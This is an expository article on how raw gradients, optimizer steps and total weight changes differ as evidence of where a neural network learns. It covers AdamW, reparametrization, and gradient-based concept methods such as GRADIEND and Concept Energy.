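# Raw gradients and optimizer updates as evidence of where a neural network learns

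## Gradient, optimizer step and total weight change

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training changes the weights a little at a time. At each step, a computer runs the network on a batch of examples, combines its errors into a single number called the loss, and calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. An algorithm called an optimizer then uses those responses to change the weights. After many thousands of steps, the network can complete a sentence or classify a photograph, and whatever it learned lies somewhere in the difference between its current and starting weights.

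Researchers have scientific and practical reasons for wanting to know where a network learns. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) gives the scientific reason, which is that nobody yet has a full account of how language models acquire knowledge during training, or of how they store and recall it. The paper also takes up a practical use, model editing. If someone wants a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris" without changing anything else, it helps to know which weights carry the fact. Similar knowledge helps someone who wants to weaken a model's bias without damaging its grammar.

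Three vectors can be used as evidence of where a network learns, each with one entry per weight. The raw gradient contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight, at the current weights and on given data. The optimizer step is the change the optimizer makes to the weights in one training step. The total weight change is the final weights minus the starting weights, which equals the sum of all the optimizer steps. Under plain gradient descent, the raw gradient and the optimizer step are proportional, so they are easy to confuse. Under the optimizers in common use, they can differ so much that the weight with the largest gradient barely changes.

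### The gradient of a linear layer

Most of a network's weights sit in linear layers. Such a layer receives a row of numbers $x$, the input activations, and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ to give the output $z = xW$. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, works through the network from the last layer to the first and finds for each layer a second row of numbers, $\delta = \partial L/\partial z$. This is the output gradient: the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to each of the layer's outputs. By the chain rule, the weight that joins input $a$ to output $b$ has the derivative $x_a\delta_b$. A text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) sends $n$ such rows through the layer, and the contributions add up:

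$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\top}\delta_i$$

Input activations affect where the gradient is large. Suppose one token has input activations (2, 0, 1) and output gradient (0.5, −0.1). The gradient matrix then has the rows (1.0, −0.2), (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.1). The second input's weights have zero gradient because its activation is zero, and the first input's weights have twice the gradient of the third's because its activation is twice as large.

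Katz and colleagues use the formula to show that the gradient matrix has rank at most $n$. For a ten-token prompt, the gradient of a 1,000 by 4,000 weight matrix has four million entries, but ten pairs of vectors, fifty thousand numbers in all, describe it completely. They then examine how an update along this gradient would change the two linear layers of a transformer's MLP block (the part of each layer that processes every token separately). In the first matrix, the update adds or subtracts copies of the inputs the layer has just received. In the second, it pushes the output towards the embedding of the target word, the vector that represents that word in the model. They call this mechanism "imprint and shift". The derivation assumes a single backward pass and an update that is a plain multiple of the gradient, which is not how most language models are trained.

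### From gradient to step

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient $g_t$ of the current batch by a small number $\eta$, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights $w_t$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

SGD with momentum puts a running average of past gradients in place of the current one:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta) g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, m_t$$

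With $\beta = 0.9$, the gradient from ten steps ago still counts about a third as much as the newest one. Gradients that keep their sign from batch to batch accumulate in $m_t$, while those that flip sign cancel. Some versions leave out the factor $(1-\beta)$, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.

AdamW goes further. It builds on Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, and it remains the standard of comparison for training large models: Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, reviews the many recent rivals and finds none that replaces it in every setting. With all operations taken weight by weight, its rules are

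$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\, w_t \;-\; \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m_t$ is the momentum, or first moment. The second moment $v_t$ is a running average of squared gradients, with one number per weight. Adam divides the momentum by the square root of $v_t$, and the constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. This division is a simple case of preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix that enlarges some directions and shrinks others before the step is taken. Adam's matrix is diagonal. The defaults of Kingma and Ba are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, so the second moment averages over about the last thousand steps. Developers of some language models set $\beta_2$ to 0.95 instead, which shortens the average to about twenty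 steps.

The hats mark a correction for the early steps. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. After one step with the default settings, $m_1$ is a tenth of the gradient and $v_1$ is a thousandth of its square, which would make the uncorrected ratio about three times its corrected size. Adam therefore divides $m_t$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $v_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$. At the first step the corrected ratio is $g_1/|g_1|$, which is plus or minus one, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same distance if we ignore $\epsilon$. In the layer above, the rows (1.0, −0.2), (0, 0), (0.5, −0.1) become (1, −1), (0, 0), (1, −1). The largest entry accounts for 77% of the gradient's squared length but only 25% of the update's, the same share as each of the other three nonzero entries.

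Later in training, Adam's steps are no longer equal across weights, but they still don't depend on the overall scale of each weight's gradients. Multiplying all of a weight's gradients by a positive constant $c$ multiplies both $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ by $c$, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Kingma and Ba loosely call this ratio, $\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, a signal-to-noise ratio. It is near plus or minus one when successive gradients agree and near zero when they cancel. A large entry in Adam's step therefore marks a weight that recent batches have pushed in the same direction, whereas a large entry in the raw gradient marks a weight to which the current loss is sensitive.

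The remaining factor, $(1-\eta\lambda)$, is weight decay, a pull of every weight towards zero. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, separated it from the gradient. The older practice was to add a penalty on squared weights to the loss. Under SGD this amounts to the same thing. Under Adam it does not, because the penalty's gradient then passes through the division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, and weights with a history of large gradients decay less than others. They prove that no choice of penalty strength reproduces true decay once the preconditioner treats weights unequally. AdamW applies the decay outside the division, at one rate for all weights. (Anyone who reconstructs steps from recorded settings should check the convention: in the 2017 algorithm the base learning rate does not multiply the decay term, and in the form above, now the usual one, it does.)

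### Two weights worked through

The location share, a natural measure of how much of a vector lies in one place, is the fraction of the vector's squared length that falls in a given layer, weight or direction. For example, suppose two weights have current gradient (1.0, 0.01) and root second moments (2.0, 0.01). The first weight's share of the raw gradient is $1.0^2/(1.0^2+0.01^2)$, or 99.99%. Dividing each entry by its root second moment gives (0.5, 1.0), and the first weight's share falls to $0.25/1.25$, or 20%.

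Now suppose the momentum is (−0.2, 0.01) instead of being equal to the current gradient. This could happen if earlier batches had left the first weight's running average at about −0.33, because a new gradient of 1.0 would bring it to −0.2. Per unit of learning rate, the step is then (+0.1, −1.0). Descent along the current gradient would lower the first weight, but the optimizer raises it. To first order, the loss on the current batch changes by $1.0 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times (-1.0) = +0.09$ times the learning rate, a slight increase. The optimizer is still working as designed, since most of its momentum comes from other batches.

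Weight decay can reverse the sign again. If the weights are (5.0, 0) and $\lambda$ is 0.1, decay contributes (−0.5, 0), and the full step becomes (−0.4, −1.0). The first weight now decreases, as it would in a descent step on its current gradient, but the decrease comes from the decay term, which doesn't depend on the data.

| Update, per unit of learning rate | First weight | Second weight | First weight's location share |
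|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, from the raw gradient | −1.0 | −0.01 | 99.99% |
| Gradient divided by root second moment | −0.5 | −1.0 | 20% |
| Momentum divided by root second moment | +0.1 | −1.0 | 1% |
| The same with weight decay | −0.4 | −1.0 | 14% |

Two researchers could disagree about where learning on this batch takes place without either making an arithmetic error. One who reads the raw gradient would report that it takes place almost entirely in the first weight, while one who compares the weights before and after the step would point to the second.

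### The total weight change

Adding up the steps of a whole run brings in a further complication, since each step starts from weights that the previous steps have altered. Consider SGD on two batches. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be their gradients at the starting weights. By the time the second batch arrives the weights have moved by $-\eta g_1$, and its gradient there is approximately $g_2 - \eta H_2 g_1$. The matrix $H_2$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the second batch's loss. It describes the curvature: how fast the gradient changes as the weights move in a given direction. The total weight change is therefore

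$$-\eta\,(g_1+g_2) + \eta^2 H_2 g_1 + \dots$$

The last term is an interaction between the two batches. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) concludes from the general form of this expansion that scaling a finished weight change is not the same as scaling the learning rate during training. For example, halving either one halves the sum of gradients, but halving the learning rate cuts the interaction term to a quarter rather than a half.

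Most work on how closely the total weight change resembles a gradient comes from model merging, where researchers fine-tune one pretrained model separately on several tasks and add the resulting weight changes, which they call task vectors. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) proves that after one epoch (one pass through the data) of full-batch gradient descent, the task vector equals the negative gradient times the learning rate. Full-batch descent uses the whole dataset to compute each gradient, so an epoch is a single step and the result restates the update rule. For several epochs, the paper obtains a sum of gradients along the path plus a curvature term of order $\eta^2$, as in the two-batch case.

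Zhou and colleagues measured gradients during fine-tuning on seven vision benchmarks. The first epoch generally contributed the most to the sum of gradient norms over five epochs, though less clearly on two of the datasets. The gradients of the first five epochs all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the gradient of the first. In short fine-tuning runs like these, an early gradient is a fair guide to the direction training took. There is no obvious reason to expect the same of pretraining from random weights, and Zhou and colleagues note that their theory does not exactly apply to optimizers such as Adam.

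With AdamW, the total weight change includes some movement that no gradient caused. A weight whose gradient is zero throughout still shrinks by the factor $(1-\eta\lambda)$ at every step. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, it loses about 9.5% of its size in a thousand steps. If it started out large, it may rank high in total weight change even though the data had no effect on it. A weight can also move far during training and return to its starting value, which gives it zero total change. A large part of the raw gradient's appeal is that a researcher can compute it on data that isolate one concept, whereas the total weight change covers everything the network learned during the run.

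### Steepest in which sense?

Textbooks call the negative gradient the direction of steepest descent, but *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) points out that this holds only if distance is Euclidean. "Steepest" means the largest drop in loss per unit of distance, so the direction depends on how we choose to measure the size of a change in the weights. The steepest-descent property therefore doesn't establish that the raw gradient is the real direction of learning any more than an optimizer's step, which may add momentum and rescaling.

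Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, set the matter out in a single formula. Choose the update $d$ that minimizes

$$g^{\top}d + \frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert d\rVert^2$$

The term $g^{\top}d$ is the predicted change in loss, the second term penalizes the size of the move, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. If size means Euclidean length, the minimizing step is $-g/\kappa$, which is gradient descent. If size means the largest change in any single coordinate, the minimizing step is $-(\lVert g\rVert_1/\kappa)\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, where $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $g$. In this second case, every weight can move as far as the one that moves most without increasing the penalty, so each weight moves that full distance in the direction that lowers the predicted loss.

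Adam reduces to this kind of sign descent when both averages are switched off ($\beta_1=\beta_2=0$), because $g/\sqrt{g^2}$ is the sign of $g$. *Why Adam Works Better with β₁ = β₂* (Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues, 2026) shows in a continuous-time model that, with the averages on, Adam's update still tracks the sign of the gradient, with a small correction, as long as the gradient keeps its sign and its size changes slowly. The first weight in the worked example doesn't meet these conditions, since its momentum and gradient have opposite signs. Measuring distance by single coordinates also makes the optimizer depend on the coordinate system used for the weights. If the axes are rotated, SGD follows the same path, rotated, but Adam's path can change, as *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) proves.

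A third choice ignores the weights as such and measures how much the network's predictions change. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a small update $d$ it is about $\tfrac12 d^{\top}Fd$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y|x)}\!\left[\nabla \log p_w(y|x)\;\nabla \log p_w(y|x)^{\top}\right]$$

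To compute $F$, we draw a label $y$ for an input $x$ from the model's own predictions, multiply the gradient of that label's log-likelihood by its own transpose, and average the resulting matrices over many inputs and labels. Steepest descent with distance measured by $F$ follows $-F^{-1}g$, the natural gradient. It takes longer steps in directions that change the predictions less.

For the same gradient of (1.0, 0.01), the three distances divide the step differently between the two weights. The first weight's share is 99.99% under Euclidean length and 50% under the largest-coordinate norm. If $F$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.0001, the squares of the root second moments in the example, the natural gradient is (0.25, 100) and the first weight's share is below 0.001%.

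The Fisher matrix $F$ also approximates the curvature of the loss. For the usual losses (squared error, and cross-entropy for classification), it equals the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the Hessian without the term containing the second derivatives of the network's output. Kunstner and colleagues bound the error of this approximation, which shrinks as the model fits the data better and is zero if the fit is perfect. For a network with a billion weights, $F$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, so practical methods such as K-FAC and EK-FAC approximate it layer by layer from input activations and output gradients.

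Kunstner and colleagues argue that Adam's second moment does not approximate the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, although Kingma and Ba describe it that way. Adam squares gradients computed from the training labels, whereas the Fisher matrix uses labels drawn from the model's predictions. The matrix built from training labels is called the "empirical Fisher", a misleading name because it is not an estimate of the Fisher matrix and need not carry any useful information about curvature. In their simple regression example, preconditioning with it distorts the descent directions so badly that plain gradient descent does better. They suggest that methods of this type succeed by adapting to the noise in the gradients. Their objection seems right, so when locating a concept, a small Adam step does not show that the loss curves sharply at that weight. The step may have been small because the gradients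 there were inconsistent.

### Two meanings of location

The location share says where a vector is long. There is another thing one might mean by asking where a network learned a concept, namely which weights' movements made the network express the concept more. To pursue this meaning a researcher needs a concept readout: a differentiable score $r$ for how strongly a model shows the concept, such as the margin between the log-probabilities of two words. For a small step $\Delta w$, the readout changes to first order by

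$$\Delta r \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial r}{\partial w_i}\,\Delta w_i$$

Each term of the sum is one weight's contribution. Contributions can be negative, and a weight can change a lot but contribute nothing if the readout is insensitive to it.

The two meanings behave differently when someone changes the units of a weight. Let the first weight of the example be stored as $u = 100\,w_1$, and let the network divide by 100 before using it. The function is the same for every input, and nobody would say that the network had now learned anything in a different place. But a unit change in $u$ does only a hundredth of what a unit change in $w_1$ does, so the derivative with respect to $u$ is a hundredth of the old one. The same movement of the network, written in terms of $u$, is a hundred times as large. Take the step (+0.1, −1.0) from above, without decay, and a readout with gradient (0.3, 0.2):

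| Quantity for the first weight | Stored as $w_1$ | Stored as $u = 100\,w_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Location share of the raw gradient | 99.99% | 50% |
| Location share of the step | 1% | 99% |
| Share of the product of readout gradient and loss gradient | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Contribution to the readout, per unit of learning rate | +0.03 | +0.03 |

Only the last row doesn't change. When the readout's gradient is multiplied by the actual step, one becomes 100 times smaller and the other 100 times larger, so their product stays the same. When two gradients are multiplied, both become 100 times smaller, so the first weight's term becomes 10,000 times smaller.

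Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, state the general rule. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the new weights with respect to the old, a step becomes $J\Delta w$ and a vector of derivatives becomes $J^{-\top}g$. Their product is unchanged, but the length of each can change unless the measure of distance is transformed too. They observe that this measure is always present, but that people usually leave it implicit, as the identity matrix, and then forget about it. A location share also uses the identity matrix implicitly, because it compares the squared sizes of entries in whatever units the weights came in.

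The invariance holds for individual weights when new coordinates rescale them one at a time. If the coordinates mix several weights together, only the sum over the mixed weights stays the same, so a layer's contribution depends less on the choice of coordinates than that of any weight inside it. The formula is also a first-order approximation, and curvature of the readout makes it inaccurate for large weight changes. It therefore suits a single step better than a total weight change. For a total change, it is safer to compute the product at every step, using the readout's gradient at the current weights, and add up the results.

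The invariance applies to a single step described in two sets of units, but training itself depends on the units. If someone retrained the rescaled network with SGD, the derivative with respect to $u$ would be 0.01 instead of 1.0, and a given change in $u$ would move the effective weight by only a hundredth as much, so the effective weight would move 10,000 times less than before. With Adam, it would move 100 times less. Because the steps would differ, the network might really learn the concept elsewhere.

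The location share of a step depends on the weights' units, but it can fairly be defended, especially within a single layer. Weights in a layer usually start out on a similar scale, and someone deciding which weights to store or freeze cares about movement in the units the optimizer used. These points give less support to multiplying the readout's gradient by the raw gradient of the loss. Under SGD, the step is the negative gradient times the learning rate, so this product, scaled by the negative learning rate, gives the first-order change in the readout. For a model trained with AdamW, the product describes a step the optimizer did not take. In the example, it implies that the first weight lowered the readout by 0.3 per unit of learning rate, but that weight raised it by 0.03.

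## Concepts read from raw gradients: the GRADIEND studies

Researchers have good reasons to study a gradient without considering what the optimizer would do with it. Adam's running averages come from a particular training run, and developers often release a model's weights without them. Anyone with the weights can compute a raw gradient, including on sentences that isolate a single concept. The training history may also be irrelevant. Someone who wants to stop a model from assuming that doctors are men needs to know which weights to change now, whether or not those weights changed when the model learned the assumption.

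### Gradients read as words

Katz and colleagues adapted the logit lens to translate a language model's gradients into words, and believed they were the first to do so. The logit lens, which a writer using the name nostalgebraist published in 2020, takes an activation vector from the middle of a model and passes it straight to the output layer, which gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. These probabilities are roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that point.

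A gradient matrix is too large to read this way row by row, but it is a sum over tokens of products $x_i^{\top}\delta_i$, where $x_i$ is the input activation and $\delta_i$ is the output gradient. In each MLP matrix, one vector of the pair has the same length as a word embedding. Katz and colleagues projected these vectors, which are $x_i$ for the first matrix and $\delta_i$ for the second.

It is less obvious why an output gradient should resemble a word. Let $p$ be the model's predicted probabilities and let $e_t$ be a vector with a one for the target word and zeros elsewhere. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output scores is

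$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat y} = p - e_t$$

Backpropagation through the output layer turns this into a weighted sum of word embeddings. The target has the negative weight $p_t - 1$, and every other word $k$ has the positive weight $p_k$, so the target should rank at or near the bottom of the projection. Since descent subtracts the gradient, the step moves the layer's output towards the target. The same vector reaches earlier layers through the residual stream, the running sum to which each transformer layer adds its output.

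Katz and colleagues checked this on GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B with 100 prompts, using plain SGD and one backward pass per prompt. When they edited GPT-2 to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the lowest-ranked word in most layers was "Paris", and some other positions gave related words such as "Macron". They also skipped the backward pass and wrote the target's embedding directly into one MLP matrix. This changed the answer to the edited prompt about as reliably as established editing methods, but edits made with one of those methods, ROME, carried over better to paraphrases.

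The optimizer affects the update but not the vectors $x_i$ and $\delta_i$, which backpropagation produces before the optimizer acts. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Adam's scaling alters the rank and the entries of each gradient matrix. For example, a single pair of vectors can produce a gradient with the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). If the root second moments are (1, 1) and (1, 2), dividing by them gives the rows (1, 2) and (2, 2), which no single pair can produce. The projected words still describe the gradient, but the matrix that Adam adds to the weights is no longer a combination of the few vectors $x_i$ and $\delta_i$.

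Later, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) applied the projection to the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many separate components. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) used a refinement, the Jacobian lens, to look for backdoors in what fine-tuning changed. The logit lens relies on the assumption that a concept in an early layer already points in the direction it will have at the output. The Jacobian lens instead uses a matrix of derivatives to translate from the layer to the output, which requires many extra backward passes when the lens is first fitted to a model. Katz and colleagues had left open whether gradients in early layers need a similar translation. A fine-tuning difference also includes the optimizer's effects, which a single backward pass does not capture.

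### How GRADIEND works

Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, set out to find a direction in weight space for a concept they had chosen in advance. The name is short for "gradient encoder decoder". Consider the sentence "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could". The factual completion is "she" and the counterfactual one is "he". Drechsel and Herbold compute the gradient of the loss with each word as the target, $g_+$ for "she" and $g_-$ for "he", and subtract:

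$$g_\pm = g_+ - g_-$$

Each loss is the negative log-probability of its target, so the difference is equal to

$$g_\pm = \nabla_W\left[\log p(\text{he}) - \log p(\text{she})\right]$$

The difference between the two gradients is the gradient of a concept readout, the margin between two words. At the output scores, the subtraction gives $(p - e_{\text{she}}) - (p - e_{\text{he}}) = e_{\text{he}} - e_{\text{she}}$. The model's predictions for all other words cancel, so the difference isolates the concept better than either gradient alone.

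A single sentence gives a noisy difference. To find what many sentences have in common, Drechsel and Herbold train a small network to predict $g_\pm$ from $g_+$. Its encoder compresses the factual gradient into one number between −1 and 1, and its decoder expands that number into a vector with one entry per weight:

$$h = \tanh(w_e^{\top} g_+ + b_e), \qquad \mathrm{dec}(h) = h\,w_d + b_d \approx g_\pm$$

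The vectors $w_e$, $w_d$ and $b_d$ each have one entry per weight under study, so for 110 million weights the add-on has about 330 million parameters. But the decoder receives only $h$ from the encoder, so all its outputs lie on one straight line in weight space.

In some training sentences "she" is factual and in others "he" is, and the gradient differences for the two kinds point in roughly opposite directions. The encoder learns to give one kind a value near +1 and the other near −1. If the values were exactly +1 and −1 and the two kinds equally common, the least-squares solution would make $w_d$ the average gradient of the margin of "he" over "she" (or the reverse, depending on the sign convention) and $b_d$ the average of all the $g_\pm$. Each $g_\pm$ favours the wrong pronoun for its sentence, so their average should weaken the link between names and pronouns without favouring either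 pronoun. Drechsel and Herbold did find that $b_d$ alone, with $h$ set to zero, worked as a debiasing direction.

The last step is the edit. The researcher chooses a value of $h$ and a strength $\alpha$, and adds the decoder's output to the model's weights $W$:

$$\widetilde W = W + \alpha\,\mathrm{dec}(h)$$

To first order, adding $\alpha g_\pm$ for the sentence about Alice to the weights raises the margin of "he" over "she" by $\alpha$ times the squared length of $g_\pm$. The procedure doesn't require a record of what the optimizer did when the model was trained.

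Drechsel and Herbold tried the method on seven language models, from DistilBERT to two versions of Llama 3.2 3B. They left out the final prediction layer so that the edit would have to change the rest of the model. For gender, the correlation between $h$ and the correct label averaged 0.98, and 0.88 when they included unrelated words, for which $h$ should be zero. They searched 15 values of $h$ and 16 strengths for the edit that best balanced the two pronouns without damaging the model's general language ability. On two standard bias tests, the edit ranked above every other single method that changes weights, though only narrowly above further training on text with the gendered words swapped. Results for race and religion were weaker, which Drechsel and Herbold attribute to noisier data and to each edit covering only one pair of groups.

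Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *The GRADIEND Python Package*, used sentiment to test whether the method learns a concept or only particular words. They trained on some positive and negative words and held out others. The encoder still separated the held-out words, but less clearly. So the direction seems to include something that words of similar sentiment share, as well as something specific to the training words.

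### German articles: rules or memory?

German definite articles depend on gender and case, and the same article can serve several combinations of the two. This makes them convenient for testing whether a language model has learned a grammatical rule or memorized the articles the rule produces.

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
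| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

A model that tracks gender and case should treat the masculine nominative "der" and the feminine genitive "der" as different, while one that has memorized which words go together might treat them as the same. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) studied four German and two multilingual models with between 109 million and 3.2 billion weights. They collected between 19,000 and 61,000 sentences from German Wikipedia for each of the twelve combinations of gender and case, then trained a separate GRADIEND for each switch between two combinations that differ in gender or case but not both.

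In one change to the method, the encoder receives the gradient for the wrong article instead of the right one, because the models were often so confident of the right article that its gradient almost vanished. When a model gives the target a probability near one, $p$ nearly equals $e_t$, so $p - e_t$ is close to zero.

To rule out general damage as the cause of any change, the researchers kept only edits that preserved at least 99% of the model's language-modelling score. Most of the resulting shifts in probability were below one percentage point, but they also appeared in slots the edit had not been trained on. In one of the clearer cases, a GermanBERT direction derived from feminine accusative and genitive sentences raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 points in the feminine genitive, where "der" is correct. The probability also rose by 1.40 points in the feminine dative and by 0.66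 points in the masculine nominative, which shares the word "der" with the training slots but neither gender nor case. On sentences without articles, it rose by 0.18 points.

Drechsel and colleagues also listed the 1,000 weights with the largest entries in each $w_d$ and found the two most similar lists for each pair of articles. Averaged over models, these lists shared 75% to 90% of their weights, depending on the articles, compared with 39% in a control group of switches between unrelated articles. They conclude that rules alone are unlikely to explain the models' behavior and that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations. Llama, the largest model, showed less of the spillover, which they tentatively interpret as a sign that larger models memorize less.

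This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model could follow the rule perfectly and still produce much of it. Such a model might compute gender and case in its middle layers and convert them into a word near the output, where the same weights would produce "der" in every slot where it is correct. The gradient for every switch between "der" and "die" also starts from the same vector at the output, because the readout is always the margin between those two words. That alone would cause some overlap among the largest weights. Drechsel and colleagues added sentences from the other slots to the training data, with "no change" as the decoder's target output. But the training loss depends only on the decoder's output for those sentences, so it doesn't penalize an edit that alters the model's predictions on them.

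The control's 39% overlap is also far above chance, since two random lists of 1,000 weights out of 109 million would share about 0.01 weights on average. Some weights probably have large gradients whatever the article, for instance because their input activations are large. If so, a ranking by raw gradient will put them near the top for almost any concept. If their gradients were also large during training, Adam's division by the root second moment would have shrunk their updates.

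### What a successful edit shows

A successful edit shows that moving the weights along a direction is sufficient to change the behaviour. It does not show that training with Adam would have used that direction. Let $g$ now be the gradient of a readout, and let $P_i$ be a positive number for each weight, such as one over Adam's root second moment. To first order, edits of strength $\alpha$ along $g$ and along its rescaled version change the readout by

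$$\alpha\sum_i g_i^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha\sum_i P_i\, g_i^2$$

Both are positive. In the earlier two-weight example, suppose the gradient (1.0, 0.01) is now the gradient of the readout. The raw direction lies almost entirely in the first weight and raises the readout by 1.00 per unit of $\alpha$. The rescaled direction lies mostly in the second weight and raises the readout by 0.51 per unit. Someone who tested only whether the edit worked would accept both directions, but would identify a different weight from each.

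An actual training step could differ further, since it includes momentum from other batches and uses a loss over whole texts. A researcher could test whether training would have used a GRADIEND direction by fine-tuning a copy of the model with AdamW on the same sentences and comparing the weight change with $w_d$. In the paper on their Python package, Drechsel and Herbold describe methods that take directions from fine-tuning differences as indirect. That is fair when the aim is to edit a model, but the fine-tuning difference is more direct evidence of where training put a concept.

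Research on model editing supports the same caution. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warns that a successful edit at some location does not by itself show that the location is necessary or the best place to edit. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) gives an example in which the editing evidence appears as strong as possible, yet the localization fails.

Still, gradients are very good at changing behaviour. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared ways of building a concept direction on 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion weights. They built directions from activations, gradients with respect to activations, and gradients with respect to weights, using both a plain average of the differences and a GRADIEND-style encoder and decoder for each. Activations were best for detecting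 a concept, while weight gradients gave the strongest edits. The encoder and decoder were typically worse at detection than the plain average. With either kind of gradient, they usually changed behaviour no more strongly than the average did, which makes sense if $w_d$ is close to an average. With activations, they typically changed it more strongly.

Drechsel and Herbold got most of the advantage of weight gradients by using gradients with respect to activations, without changing any weights, at least when they could select the best layer. If an intervention on the activations can do most of what an edit to the weights does, the edit's success gives little reason to think the concept is stored in those particular weights. None of the six methods rescales gradients as Adam does, so we can't tell from the comparison whether editing along a raw gradient direction works better than editing along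 a preconditioned one.

### Concept Energy

GRADIEND is used to find how to change a trained model. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, instead use gradients to study when during pretraining the loss is sensitive to a concept. They examined 19 checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000, of the language models Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Their 12 concepts range from word frequency and parts of speech to types of named entity.

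They first locate each concept with a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the concept from the activations in the residual stream. The probe's weights define a subspace of $k$ dimensions out of $d$. They then compute the gradient $g$ of the next-token loss with respect to the same activations, at up to eight positions in each of 1,000 text sequences. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is

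$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j g_j^{\top}$$

If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the concept's subspace, the fraction of the gradients' total squared length that falls in the subspace is

$$\pi = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(U^{\top} G\, U)}{\mathrm{tr}(G)}$$

This is a location share, but for activations. A random subspace would contain a fraction $k/d$ on average, so Wang and colleagues use $\log_2\left(\pi/(k/d)\right)$ as their score. For parts of speech in Pythia-410M, $k$ is 15 and $d$ is 1,024, so a random subspace would contain about 1.5%, and a share of 6% would score about 2.

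A probe can also succeed by memorizing a label for each word. To correct for this, they train a second probe on labels assigned to words at random, and subtract its score. The result is Concept Energy. They correct the probe's accuracy in the same way, and compare the step at which that accuracy rises fastest with the step at which Concept Energy peaks. The order depends on which feature of the energy curve they use:

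| Energy event | Pythia-410M: earlier / same / later than probe accuracy | Pythia-1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of all positive energy reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The main result uses the earliest peak because the hypothesis concerns the first episode of sensitivity. An earliest peak cannot come after the highest one, so this choice favours the hypothesis. Nearly half of the curves for individual layers have more than one peak. The results support the claim that gradients first concentrate on a concept at or before the fastest improvement in the probe, but not the stronger claim that most of the concentration comes before that improvement.

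In a separate test of subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M, the energy peaked at about step 357 and probe accuracy rose fastest at about step 297. Wang and colleagues considered these close enough to count as simultaneous. The model's choices between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences improved fastest later, at about step 1,414.

Wang and colleagues caution that Concept Energy does not show that the model uses a concept. It also does not show whether the loss is strengthening or weakening the concept, because squaring the gradients removes their signs.

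The optimizer's rescaling does not directly affect Concept Energy, because the measure uses gradients with respect to activations. Adam keeps a second moment for each weight but none for activations, which it changes only through the weights. In a linear layer that adds its output to the residual stream, the gradient with respect to the stream is the $\delta$ in the weight gradient $x^{\top}\delta$. Adam acts only after backpropagation has multiplied $\delta$ by the layer's inputs. Switching from Adam to SGD at a given checkpoint would therefore leave Concept Energy at that checkpoint unchanged.

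The result could be different at the next checkpoint. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models with Adam, and the weights at each checkpoint come from all the steps before it. Both the probe's subspace and the gradients depend on those weights. Training with SGD would have produced different weights, and the energy curves might have peaked at other times or in other layers.

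## Modular arithmetic: directions found from gradients and from AdamW updates

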